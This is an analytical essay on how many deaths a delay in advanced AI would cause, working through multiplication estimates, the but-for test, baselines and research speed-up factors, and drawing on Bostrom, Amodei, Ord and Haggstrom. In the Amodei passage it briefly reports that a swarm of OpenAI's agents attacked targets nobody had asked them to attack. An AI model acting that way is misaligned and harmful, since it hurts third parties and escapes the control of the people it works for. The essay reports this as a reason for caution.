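# How many deaths a delay in advanced AI would cause

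## The claim that delaying AI costs lives, and the sum behind it

Advanced AI means AI that can do scientific research at least as well as human scientists. Writers also call it AGI (artificial general intelligence), superintelligence or powerful AI, and the differences between these terms matter little for this question. Many of them expect it to speed up medicine enormously. Many also think it might escape human control and kill everyone, which is why some researchers, campaigners and, recently, heads of AI companies want to delay it. Their opponents answer that a delay would lead to more deaths, because people die every day of diseases that advanced AI could have cured.

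Estimates of the deaths caused by delaying AI usually multiply the number of people who die each day by the number of days of delay. About 170,000 people die each day worldwide, so by this method a one-year delay would cause 62 million deaths and a ten-year delay 620 million. The daily figure is fairly reliable, but it is doubtful that all of these people would have lived if AI had not been delayed. That would require cures to be delayed by exactly as long as AI, among other conditions.

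### Who makes the claim

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) makes the fullest case that delaying AI would cause deaths. Bostrom, a philosopher known partly for warning about AI, compares a world that develops superintelligence with one that doesn't. Without superintelligence, 170,000 people would go on dying every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and the danger from other new technologies would probably grow. With it, AI might kill everyone, but if it didn't, medicine could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Bostrom likens the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous bypass operation. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics of AI companies often use, because the patient may die in surgery but will die somewhat later without it.

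His first calculation is short. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it they have 1,400, because medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% (and 1 divided by 0.0007 is roughly 1,400). Let x be the chance that launching the AI kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

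(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If the cures added only 20 years of life, so that people could expect 60 years instead of 1,400, the same inequality would put the limit at 33%. So the startling 97% owes most of its height to the assumption that AI defeats ageing.

That comparison is between now and never, so it leaves out a delay. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then models waiting, during which safety work lowers the risk while people keep dying. He writes that the analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. It counts only the interests of people who already exist, and in replies to readers on the forum LessWrong, he said he would not argue that this moral stance is the correct one, or the one he would endorse all things considered.

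Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, regards the disclaimer as a deniability clause attached to a reckless recommendation. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people care about besides their own well-being, and says nothing about asking for anyone's consent. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. These are serious objections to basing the policy on the death count alone, but they don't change the count.

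Opponents of a pause have also put the claim more briefly, as "if no one builds it, everyone dies". This reverses the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book against superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom uses the reversed title, as does wolajacy (2026) in the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. It is a reasonable claim about never building advanced AI, at least for people who think nothing else will stop ageing in their lifetime, but it gives no estimate of how many deaths a five-year delay would cause.

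People who want a slowdown sometimes also argue that delaying AI would cause deaths. They start from the roughly 150,000 people who die each day, nearly all of whom sufficiently advanced medicine could save, and the five million families a year who lose a child under five. Tens of thousands of scientists, engineers and policymakers now work on such problems. They argue that once AI can match the best researchers, computers could run hundreds of millions of copies for medical research, more than a thousand times the present effort. Anyone who expects a cure for cancer around 2200 at today's pace should then expect a good chance of one within years of advanced AI. Someone can believe all of this, and have grandparents in their nineties, and still want AI to come slowly, because an unrecoverable catastrophe is worse than a delayed benefit.

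Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is in much the same position, and he runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Yet he asks the industry to slow the pace at which it makes models more capable, although Haggstrom, writing about one of his earlier essays, had accused him of wanting full speed. Amodei's two reasons for slowing down are that AI has begun to do much of the work of building the next AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on making them safe. By the multiplication above, that delay would cause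 between 62 and 124 million deaths.

Opponents of delay can make their case even while accepting that AI might kill everyone. If the chance of that is 2% and a ten-year pause would halve it, the pause would reduce the risk of dying from AI by one percentage point. Yearly deaths worldwide are about 63 million and should reach about 74 million in 2035. At an average of 68 million a year, a ten-year pause would lose 680 million lives, or 8.3% of the people now alive. Even a two-year pause would fail this comparison. The obvious reply is that the risk figures are guesses, and that someone who expects a pause to remove more than about one percentage point of risk per year would reach the opposite conclusion.

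The risk of dying during a delay also varies greatly with age and health. A 25-year-old man in the United States has roughly a 4% chance of dying before he is 45, and car accidents account for some of that. A twenty-year delay is much less risky for him than for an 80-year-old, and Bostrom likewise says that the old and the sick should want AI sooner than the young and healthy.

Some of these opponents go further and deny that the survival of humankind is a decisive reason for delay. They argue that an asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, whereas AIs that displaced human beings might carry on a civilisation of their own, with lives that are perhaps worth as much. On this view, only the deaths of people now living are left to weigh on each side, and someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15% should want AI sooner. The argument depends on AI lives being worth roughly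 as much as human lives, and there is very little evidence for or against that. Many people also say openly that they care whether human beings survive, and see no need to apologise for it.

### The sum in its simplest form

The calculation below is simple and uses rounder and more pessimistic numbers than the one above. It assumes 60 million deaths a year, a world population of 8 billion, 40 years until advanced AI if nobody interferes, and a ten-year pause that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%.

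| | No pause | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Years until advanced AI | 40 | 50 |
| Deaths before it arrives | 2.4 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Chance that it kills everyone | 10% | 5% |
| Expected deaths from that | 800 million | 400 million |
| Total expected deaths | 3.2 billion | 3.4 billion |

The pause adds 600 million deaths before AI arrives and reduces expected deaths from catastrophe by 400 million, a net increase of 200 million expected deaths.

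The guess of 40 years turns out to make no difference. It stands in both columns and drops out when one total is taken from the other. With d for deaths per year, N for the length of the delay in years, W for the world's population, and p₀ and p₁ for the chance of catastrophe without and with the delay, what remains is

extra deaths = d × N − (p₀ − p₁) × W.

The two sides balance when the fall in risk equals d × N / W. With the numbers in the table, a ten-year pause would have to lower the risk by 600 million / 8 billion, or 7.5 percentage points, which is 0.75 points per year. If the pause cut the risk from 10% to 2%, it would save a net 40 million lives. If it cut the risk only to 5%, there would be a net loss of 200 million lives. Nobody can measure the risk well enough to tell which estimate is right. For a delay of one or two years, such as Amodei asks for, the risk would have to fall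 by about 0.75 or 1.5 points, which is not much if the risk is anywhere near as high as he fears.

People have argued about the second term of the formula for years, and most of those who do this sum know that it is uncertain. The first term, 60 million times ten, is not a plain fact about the world, but it looks like one and gets far less attention.

In the table, deaths stop on the day advanced AI arrives, unless the AI kills everyone. In Bostrom's model they nearly stop, because a successful launch immediately cuts the yearly risk of death from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,400. Yet when he discusses AI that falls just short of that level elsewhere in the paper, he notes that new medicines must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach most of the world. Cures designed by a better AI would probably also take time to reach patients.

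This is plainly false as a picture of the future, but it might not affect the sum. If people go on dying for eight years after AI arrives in both columns, those years cancel just as the 40 did. The sum will be off if the two periods differ in length.

The simple sum also gives the wrong answer if both chances of catastrophe are 100%, so that AI kills everyone whenever it comes. A ten-year pause now would then give the world's population about 80 billion more years of life in total, but the formula counts it as a loss of 600 million lives.

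### The but-for test and the baseline

The sum is wrong because it counts deaths that happen during the delay, whether or not the delay caused them. Lawyers use the but-for test to decide whether one thing caused another. Since everyone dies eventually, a death counts as caused by the delay under this test only if the person would have lived longer without the delay. If AI is certain to kill everyone, nobody would have lived longer without the delay, so the delay causes no deaths.

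The test makes a smaller difference in the napkin sum if we assume that the pause never turns a good outcome into a bad one and leave aside people not yet born.

- In 90 futures out of 100, AI goes well with or without the pause, and the pause costs 600 million lives.
- In 5 futures, AI would have killed everyone without the pause and goes well with it. The pause saves the 7.4 billion people who live to see the end of it. The 600 million who die in the meantime would have died even sooner.
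- In the last 5, AI kills everyone either way, only later.

On average, the pause then loses 540 million lives and saves 370 million, a net loss of 170 million instead of 200 million. The correction grows with the risk. If AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone and the pause did not change that risk, the simple sum would still give 600 million lives lost, while the but-for test would give 300 million.

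The test compares the delay with another course of events, called the baseline. For example, a patient has a slow disease that will kill her in 2036 unless a cure reaches her first. A government policy delays advanced AI by five years, from 2030 to 2035. The cure takes another two years and reaches patients in 2037, a year after she dies. Whether the policy caused her death depends on the baseline.

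| Baseline: what happens without the policy | Her fate in it | Is her death due to the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives in 2030 and goes well; the cure comes in 2032 | She recovers | Yes |
| A shortage of chips holds AI back until 2035 anyway | She dies in 2036 | No |
| AI arrives in 2030 and kills everyone | She dies in 2030 | No, she gains six years |
| Nobody ever builds advanced AI | She dies in 2036 | No |

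The patient, disease and date of death are the same in every row, and only the comparison changes. The last row shows how people in this debate misunderstand each other. Compared with a world that never builds advanced AI, a delayed AI harms nobody and saves everyone it reaches after 2037. But the same AI comes five years too late if the comparison is a world where AI arrives in 2030 and goes well. A person who says that 170,000 people die for every day without AI, and then uses that figure to argue against a five-year delay, has switched from the first comparison to the second. That switch may be legitimate, but it needs the premises below.

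The sensible baseline for estimating a policy's effect is whatever would most likely have happened without it, with everything else left to run its course. Nobody knows what that is, so the estimate should weight each possibility by its probability. Someone who gives the first row a 70% chance, the chip shortage 20% and the catastrophe 10% should attribute seven tenths of this woman's death to the policy. The test can't settle whether withholding a cure from her counts as harming her or only as failing to help.

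### What the multiplication needs

Estimates of the deaths caused by delay start from slightly different death rates. The lower figure is 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year. The napkin calculation uses 60 million a year (about 164,000 a day), and another estimate uses 63 million (about 173,000 a day). Bostrom's model of waiting assumes a much higher rate, since a yearly risk of 1 in 40 for everybody would mean 200 million deaths a year. The rest of this report uses 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year.

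The baseline is a world in which advanced AI arrives without delay and goes well. Compared with that world, a delay causes d × N deaths if four premises hold.

1. The policy really delays advanced AI by N years. A ten-year ban need not do that. Bostrom lists ways in which a pause could leak: developers might move to other countries or work in secret, and chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI leaps forward once the ban ends. A ban that sets AI back by only four years costs at most 248 million lives, however long it stays on the books. The error can also run the other way. Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium might harden into a permanent one. wolajacy argues that heavy investment drives progress at the moment, that a pause would break the momentum, and that an "AI winter" would follow in which only the slow improvement of chips carried the field forward. If that is right,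 a short pause could mean a long delay. Amodei's proposal doesn't stop the training of models at all, so nobody can read the length of its delay off a calendar.

2. Advanced AI would in time prevent most deaths. The multiplication uses every death there is, including accidents, murders and wars, and also the deaths of people who cannot pay for treatments that already exist. That last group is large, and better research does nothing for it unless treatments also become cheap or somebody else pays. If AI would prevent only a share f of deaths, the cost is f × d × N; with f at three quarters, ten years cost 465 million lives instead of 620 million. A good deal also depends on whether AI can treat ageing itself. If it can't, many of the people it saves from cancer will die of a stroke or of dementia a few years later, and a cure that comes late takes those few years from them. The sum counts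 each of them as one life, the same as a child who would have lived to be 80.

3. Every cure reaches patients N years later. The time by which a cure slips because AI came late is its shift, and the multiplication quietly sets the shift equal to the delay. The letter N appears once in the formula and does two jobs. The shift will be shorter than N if medical research without advanced AI finds the same cure in the meantime. Several of Bostrom's critics on LessWrong complain that he gives that possibility too little room in a paper that is otherwise thorough about uncertainty. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would allow people to wait longer for AI, though he finds that it has been slow so far. The shift will also be shorter if something other than discovery, such as a trial or a factory, sets the date on which patients get the cure. When a delay of ten years shifts the cures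 by only three, it costs 186 million lives.

4. Nothing else would have caused the same delay. This is the chip shortage from the table of baselines. If the shortage alone would have held AI back for three of the five years, the policy adds only two, and it answers for 124 million deaths instead of 310 million.

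## When cures slip by exactly as long as AI does

Suppose someone expects advanced AI in 2035 and a cure for cancer in 2040. If AI slips to 2040, the multiplication is correct only if the cure slips to 2045. The experiments, trials, factory construction and arguments about who pays would then still take five years, but start five years later.

Stated exactly, the assumption is that the number of deaths in a year depends only on how long ago advanced AI arrived. If T is the year of arrival and d(t) is the number of deaths in year t, then

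d(t) = g(t − T),

where g is the same curve whatever the value of T. It gives the deaths in the fifth year before AI, the first year after it, the twentieth year after it and so on, and the calendar plays no part. A delay is then a pure shift, which moves the whole curve to the right and does nothing else to it. The shift ratio is 1.

The assumption excludes any progress that doesn't depend on when AI arrives, such as ordinary medical research that continues during the delay. It is a strong assumption but a defensible one. If cancer would stay incurable until 2200 without advanced AI, other research is unlikely to find a cure during a five-year delay.

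### The area between two curves

Let d₀ be the number of deaths a year before advanced AI, and d₁ the number once its cures have spread. Draw yearly deaths against time, once for AI on schedule and once for AI N years late. Both curves run level at d₀, come down, and run level again at d₁. Since they have the same shape, the late curve passes every height exactly N years after the other one. The space between them is therefore N years wide all the way down from d₀ to d₁, and its area is

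extra deaths = N × (d₀ − d₁).

A numerical example gives the same result. Suppose 62 million people die each year, and AI reduces that to 40 million, then 20 million, then 6 million.

| Deaths (millions) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on schedule | 62 | 40 | 20 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 140 |
| AI one year late | 62 | 62 | 40 | 20 | 6 | 6 | 196 |

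The late row has one more 62 and one fewer 6 than the row above. The other numbers appear in both rows and cancel, which leaves 56 million extra deaths. This difference would be the same if the 40 and the 20 were replaced by any other numbers in both rows.

So the speed of the roll-out doesn't affect how many deaths the delay causes. A slow roll-out leads to a great many deaths, but they happen with or without the delay. If every new drug needs ten years of trials, and the trials can't begin until AI has designed the drug, then a one-year delay causes exactly as many deaths as it would if patients got the drugs as soon as AI designed them.

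### 56 million deaths for one year

The 62 and the 6 in the table are meant as realistic values of d₀ and d₁. For d₀, 62 million is if anything slightly low. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu 2023, since updated) gives 63 million deaths for 2025, and *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, implies 64 million.

One possible value for d₁ is the yearly risk of death that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. Applied to 8.2 billion people, it gives 5.9 million deaths a year. Most would be from accidents, violence and suicide, since those are what kill healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, and they would happen whether or not AI came late. Bostrom considers the figure cautious because superintelligence might prevent some of these deaths too. Subtracting them from current yearly deaths, a one-year delay causes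 about 56 million deaths and a ten-year delay about 560 million, 10% less than the plain multiplication gives.

His model uses a yearly risk of death before launch of 1 in 40, about three times today's rate of 1 in 130. It therefore overstates the deaths during a delay of a few years by a factor of about three.

This matters a good deal for his results. In the simplest version of the model, with no discounting of later years, the best time to wait is

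t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

where p₀ is the chance of catastrophe today, r the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly risks of death before and after launch. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. With m₀ at 1 in 40, the best wait is about eight months. With the real death rate it is about eleven years. The true answer would be a little shorter than that, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would be nowhere near eight months.

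A slower roll-out spreads the 56 million deaths over more years. Suppose AI is due at the start of 2030, and its cures then lower annual deaths by a further 2.8 million each year for 20 years. The policy delays AI to the start of 2031.

| Year | Deaths, AI on schedule (millions) | Deaths, AI one year late (millions) | Extra deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 0 |
| 2030 | 59.2 | 62.0 | 2.8 |
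| 2031 | 56.4 | 59.2 | 2.8 |
| 2040 | 31.2 | 34.0 | 2.8 |
| 2049 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| 2050 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

At 2.8 million deaths a year, the total over twenty years is again 56 million. But only 2.8 million of those deaths occur in 2030, the year of the delay. The other 53 million occur over the following 19 years, when AI is already at work.

### Who dies, and when

Under the same roll-out, a five-year pause causes 280 million deaths. In the first year, 2.8 million more people die than would have died without the pause, in the second 5.6 million, and so on up to 14 million in the fifth, for a total of 42 million during the pause. In those five years 310 million people die, so 268 million of them, or 86%, would have died in those years anyway. The other 238 million deaths that the pause causes come after it ends.

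Even this assumes that the pause begins on the day AI would otherwise have arrived. Real pauses would probably begin earlier. If AI is due in ten years and governments stop work on it for five years starting today, the 280 million deaths caused by the pause don't begin until five years after it ends.

Suppose a pause in AI delays a cure by N years, from year C to year C + N. The delay kills the people who die of the disease between those years, since they would have lived long enough to get the cure on schedule. These deaths start when the cure was due, which may be long after the pause began.

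*The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2002) tells a story in which each day of delay adds a day of deaths. A dragon eats 100,000 people a day. After nearly twelve years of work, a missile that can kill it is ready a week before the launch date. Launching at once would save 700,000 people, but the king refuses and orders the engineers to check everything again, because a miss would set the project back by four years. On the last evening, a young clerk whose father is on the last train to the dragon's mountain jumps the fence and shouts for someone to stop it.

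The king's decision is defensible. If the missile missed, the dragon would kill another 146 million people over four years, so a week of checks is justified, even though 700,000 people will die during it, if it lowers the chance of a miss by about half a percentage point. The clerk is also right that the wait will kill his father. The deaths will stop as soon as the dragon is killed, so everyone who dies because of the extra week will die during it, and the ministry knows their names. The extra week makes no difference to the billion people who realised twelve years earlier, on the morning after the king approved the project, that their turn would come before the missile was ready.

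People who argue against a pause on AI tend to picture someone who is already dying. In one popular version, a terminally ill patient will die before Christmas. A pause would cause her death only if, without it, advanced AI would arrive, find a cure and get it to her before then. If AI is even two years away, she dies on the same day with or without a pause.

The moratorium would still kill people, but different ones. Suppose the cure for her disease would reach patients at the start of 2036, and a six-month moratorium delays it to July. The people killed would be those who die of the disease between January and July 2036 because the cure isn't there yet, and many of them feel well today. Amodei's father, whose disease became curable a few years after his death, is a better example than the patient. If something delayed that research by those few years, that delay caused his death.

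The argument about the patient still has some force for people with more time. Nobody knows when AI will arrive, so someone with five years to live has some chance of a cure in the fourth, and a moratorium reduces that chance. Someone who will die within months has almost no chance to lose, and it is a little unkind to suggest otherwise to her. Nobody knows who the actual victims of a delay would be, including the victims themselves, but that doesn't reduce the number of deaths.

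### When the pause comes late

The formula uses d₀ on the assumption that the death rate stays at today's level during the delay. More generally, a pause holds the world at whatever point it has reached, and each year of the pause causes extra deaths equal to the yearly deaths at that point minus d₁.

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two parts, the years until AI is technically ready and a deliberate pause between that date and its release. If the death rate is the same in both, a year's delay in either means 56 million more deaths. But he argues that safety research will go much faster during the pause, when researchers can test the real system and use its help, and will then slow as the easy gains run out. He therefore advises reaching the capability quickly and pausing just before release, usually for months or a few years. If a year's delay really does cause the same number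 of deaths in either part, this is good advice, but it relies on people being willing to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping.

The death rate might change by then, however. Systems just short of full AGI could spread the means to make new bioweapons, or could set off a major war. If yearly deaths doubled to 124 million and would still fall to 6 million after release, each year of pausing at that point would cause 118 million extra deaths. If such systems had instead already brought the yearly death rate down to 1 in 1,400, a pause would cause no extra deaths. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in the death rate is more likely than a sudden fall, since new medicines arrive slowly.

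He also models the optimistic case. The best pauses become longer, but not dramatically so, because most of the safety gains have already come and he discounts later years of life by 3% a year. Halving the discount rate lengthens them further, especially where the risk is still high. Even if nobody dies for lack of AI, release eventually becomes the better choice in his model, because people would miss out on a better life while they waited.

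### If AI cures less, or never delivers

Someone who doubts that AI will do so much for medicine can use a higher d₁. If AI prevents only a quarter of deaths, 46.5 million people still die each year. A one-year delay then causes 15.5 million deaths, and a ten-year delay causes 155 million.

AI may also fail to deliver anything. Let q be the chance that it arrives, doesn't kill everyone, and produces cures that patients actually get. The expected cost is then

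q × N × (d₀ − d₁).

| Expected deaths per year of delay (millions) | q = 100% | q = 50% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cuts the yearly risk to 1 in 1,400 | 56 | 28 | 5.6 |
| AI prevents half of deaths | 31 | 15.5 | 3.1 |
| AI prevents a quarter of deaths | 15.5 | 7.8 | 1.6 |

The estimates in the table range from 56 million deaths down to 1.6 million, though all of them assume that cures slip by exactly as long as AI does. They also assume that q is the same with or without the delay. If the delay makes AI safer, or makes it more likely that nobody ever builds it, then q changes too, and a pure shift in timing doesn't capture that effect. The estimates are also averages, so an expected 5.6 million deaths means a nine in ten chance of no deaths and a one in ten chance of 56 million.

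The formula is unreliable when AI cures some diseases but not ageing. It assumes that deaths settle at a lower level, but they would fall when the cure came and rise again as the survivors grew old. If they rose all the way back to d₀, the formula would give zero extra deaths for a delay of any length. That is correct in a sense, because over a long enough period everyone now alive dies with or without the delay, but it is useless because it leaves out the years of life that many people would lose.

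In such a case it makes more sense to count the years of life lost. In Bostrom's case, cures add only 20 years of life. If they work for everyone as soon as they arrive, a one-year delay means that about 62 million people miss them and lose 20 years each, or 1.2 billion years in total. With a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,400, the 56 million people lose about 1,400 years each, or 78 billion years. The two death counts are almost the same, but the second loss of years is more than 60 times the first.

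### People not yet born

A delay in AI wouldn't delay population growth either. The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Deaths will rise faster than that because the population is also ageing. Births stay near 135 million a year for the next two decades and then decline slowly, and StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* shows deaths overtaking births in 2084. So d₀ isn't fixed, and a delay of AI from 2080 to 2081 would cause far more deaths than one from 2030 to 2031, if all the other assumptions held.

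If AI is due in 2035, the 56 million deaths include those of roughly five million children under five who have not been born yet. Anyone who wants to count only people who exist now, as Bostrom does, would have to leave them out. The difference is small for a delay in the next few years.

The loss from a delay becomes enormous for someone who counts all future people. One utilitarian argument starts from the number of people who could live around the stars of our galactic supercluster, some 10²³ at any one time if each star supports ten billion. Each second of delay in settling those stars then loses more than ten trillion lives that might have been worth living. This argument applies the pure shift to unborn people instead of dying ones, and it seems to make any delay unforgivable.

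The argument still favours safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years removes only a tiny fraction of what could exist, whereas extinction removes all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom acknowledges in his paper on timing that very long delays can be right for those who take future generations into account.

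Both conclusions come from the same comparison. A year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by one year's loss divided by everything at stake. That is 0.75 percentage points for people now alive, as in the napkin calculation, and 1 part in a billion for a civilisation that might last a billion years. Much of the disagreement over delay is therefore about whom to count, and better figures on yearly deaths wouldn't settle it.

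Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, gives the general form of the argument. He plots the value of humanity at each moment, by almost any measure that can be added up over time, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. An advancement moves the curve earlier by a short time δt. If humanity's end date is fixed, say by the burning out of the sun, the world skips a slice of the future at today's level v₀ and gains a slice at the final level v_τ. The rest stays the same, so the gain is roughly

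(v_τ − v₀) × δt.

A delay is an advancement with a minus sign, and replacing value with yearly deaths in Ord's formula gives the formula for the 56 million deaths. Ord's result doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, just as the death count doesn't depend on the roll-out. His result also doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts. A year's delay loses as much value in a future of a million years as in one of a billion, if both end at the same level, whereas extinction loses about a thousand times more in the longer one.

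Delay becomes beneficial if progress itself brings about humanity's end. Suppose a dangerous invention will end humanity whenever it comes. Advancing progress then brings the end forward along with everything else, so the net effect is to remove a period of life at today's level, whereas a delay adds such a period. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* illustrates this with a curve of quality of life that climbs for many years and then falls. Moving the curve a year earlier makes each year of the climb better but the years after the peak worse, and in the example that loss outweighs the gains. The same reasoning applies to the earlier case of an AI that is certain to kill everyone.

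Ord argues that if somebody else would have made an invention anyway, whoever makes it first has only brought it forward, even if it speeds up all later progress and a world that never got it would be far worse off. He thinks this is probably true of farming, which began independently in at least five parts of the world. The point applies to the people building AI as well as to those who want to stop them. On the one-to-one assumption, a company that brings advanced AI forward by a year can claim to have saved 56 million lives, but not the billions that AI would have saved if it had arrived a year later without the company.

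## Medical progress that continues during the delay

Biologists and doctors would keep working during a delay. If governments held advanced AI back for ten years, researchers would find some cures without it and leave it less work to do on the others. A cure can therefore be delayed by less time than AI is, which brings the shift ratio below 1. How far below depends mostly on how fast advanced AI would work, but the ratio is closer to 1 than people who favour a delay might expect.

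### The head start

Suppose a cure needs W more years of research at the ordinary pace, counted from today, and advanced AI arrives in T years. Researchers do T years of the work before then, which leaves W − T. AI gets through k years of ordinary research in each calendar year, so it needs (W − T)/k years for the rest, and the cure comes after

T + (W − T)/k years.

If AI comes N years later, T becomes T + N, and the cure comes after

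T + N + (W − T − N)/k years.

Subtracting the earlier date from the later one gives

shift = N − N/k = N(1 − 1/k).

W and T drop out. The term N/k is the value of the head start, because researchers do N years of work during the delay that AI would have done in only N/k years.

For example, if a cure needs 30 more years of ordinary research from 2026 and k is 10, an AI that arrives in 2036 does the remaining 20 years of work in two years and finishes in 2038. An AI that arrives in 2041 does the remaining 15 years of work in a year and a half and finishes in the middle of 2042. The five-year delay in AI therefore delays the cure by four and a half years, because the ordinary research done in the meantime saves the AI six months.

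The formula applies only if medical work remains when the delayed AI arrives. Ordinary research may complete that work first, as it does in two rows of this table, where k is always 10 and the delay is always five years.

| Ordinary research still needed in 2026 | Cure if AI arrives in 2036 | Cure if AI arrives in 2041 | Shift (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2031.0 | 2031.0 | 0 |
| 12 years | 2036.2 | 2038.0 | 1.8 |
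| 30 years | 2038.0 | 2042.5 | 4.5 |
| 165 years | 2051.5 | 2056.0 | 4.5 |

The delay makes no difference to a cure that researchers would find by 2031 without advanced AI, and little difference to one they would find in 2038. Cures that need 15 or more years of ordinary research all arrive 4.5 years later. In general, the delay postpones a cure by (1 − 1/k) times N or W − T, whichever is smaller, and by zero if W is less than T. Here N is the length of the delay in years, k is the factor by which AI speeds up research, W is the number of years of ordinary research the cure needs, and T is the number of years until advanced AI would arrive without the delay.

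The model assumes that AI continues research from wherever people have left off and speeds up all of it equally. It may therefore overestimate or underestimate how much time the head start saves. If AI would approach the disease in a way that doesn't use the earlier findings, the head start saves no time and the cure arrives the full N years later. If researchers spend the delay on slow work that AI can't speed up, such as following patients for a decade, the head start saves more than N/k years.

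### How fast advanced AI would work

Amodei made the best-known forecast of k in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), predicting that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That makes k about 10 and the shift ratio about 0.9, though the ranges allow k to be as low as 5 (50 years of progress in 10, a ratio of 0.8) or as high as 20 (100 years in 5, a ratio of 0.95).

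Amodei's tenfold figure starts from his view that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing with CRISPR. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many clever AIs could work on them in parallel. He concludes that such discoveries could come ten times as often or more, and that the rest of medical progress mostly follows from them.

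The weak point is the word "mostly". Suppose the big discoveries account for half of all progress and speed up tenfold, while the other half continues at its ordinary pace. Then k is 5.5 and the ratio is 0.82, a bit lower than 0.9. A ten-year delay would still put off cures by more than eight years.

Other forecasts give similar ratios. A forecast that cancer will be cured in 2200 at today's pace, but in 2040 if AI arrives in 2035, implies that AI will do 165 years of research in five. That makes k 33 and the ratio 0.97, so a ten-year delay in AI would move the cure from 2040 to late 2049. A much more pessimistic guess is that medicine will defeat ageing in 50 to 100 years with superintelligence and in 1,000 or more without it. Many people now alive would then die even with superintelligence, but k would still be between 10 and 20, and the ratio between 0.9 and 0.95.

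The table below converts k into deaths. It assumes, as before, that AI would eventually cut yearly deaths from 62 million to 6 million, and that all the cures are delayed in the same proportion.

| Speed-up factor k | Shift ratio | Deaths per year of delay (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 28 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 45 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 50 |
| 33 | 0.97 | 54 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 55 |

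The more AI speeds up research, the closer a year's delay in AI comes to delaying cures by a full year. A very fast AI has little room to make up for lost time, because it would finish soon after it arrived whether or not it was delayed. If it found every cure on its first day, each day's delay in AI would delay every cure by a day. Ordinary research during the delay shortens the wait for cures, but if AI is ten times as fast, that research does only a tenth of what AI would have done in the same time.

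Continued medical progress would take only 10% off the death count if AI speeds up research as much as Amodei hopes, but half if AI only doubles the speed of research. The argument that medicine will keep improving in the meantime is therefore much stronger for people who expect the smaller speedup. Whether AI makes research ten or a hundred times as fast makes little difference to the number of deaths from a delay, although it matters a lot for the future of medicine.

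However, Amodei expects research to speed up gradually. He thinks slow experiments, missing data and legal requirements will hold AI back at first, and that it will find ways around them over time. He is also open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Glenn Lockwood agrees entirely in his notes on the essay. Even over ten years, 1,000 years of progress averages 100 a year, so both beliefs can be true only if research starts slower than that and then accelerates.

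If AI's research speed changes over time, k in the formula must be its speed on the day the cure arrives. Suppose AI does 2 years of research in its first year, 8 in its second and 20 in its third, and a cure needs 20 more years of research when AI arrives. AI finds the cure in two and a half years, at an average of 8 years of research a year. If AI comes a year later, 19 years of research are left, which take it 2.45 years. The cure is therefore delayed by 0.95 years, the same as with a steady k of 20, whereas a steady k of 8 would give 0.875. A slow start reduces the harm from a delay by less than the average speed would suggest.

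### AI that already exists

A pause at the frontier stops developers from building more capable models, but scientists can go on using the models they have. If those models already make medical research r times as fast as it would be with no AI at all, then a pause of N years produces r × N years of ordinary research, and the formula becomes

shift = N(1 − r/k).

With r at 2 and k at 10, the ratio is 0.8. A ten-year pause then delays cures by eight years and causes 448 million deaths, compared with 504 million if existing AI were useless for medicine. This calculation requires r and k to be measured against the same baseline. If the human biologists in Amodei's forecast already have today's AI tools, his factor of 10 is a speedup over AI-assisted research, and the ratio returns to 0.9.

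The formula also works for AI that improves gradually. Suppose AI lets medical researchers do 2 years' worth of ordinary research this year, 4 next year, then 6, 8 and 10, and 10 every year after that. A cure that needs 50 years of ordinary research comes after 7 years. If developers pause AI progress for a year now, researchers do 2 years' worth both this year and next, and the cure comes after 7.8 years. If developers pause in the fourth year instead, researchers do 8 years' worth in both the fourth and fifth years, and the cure comes after 7.2 years, a quarter of the delay caused by pausing now.

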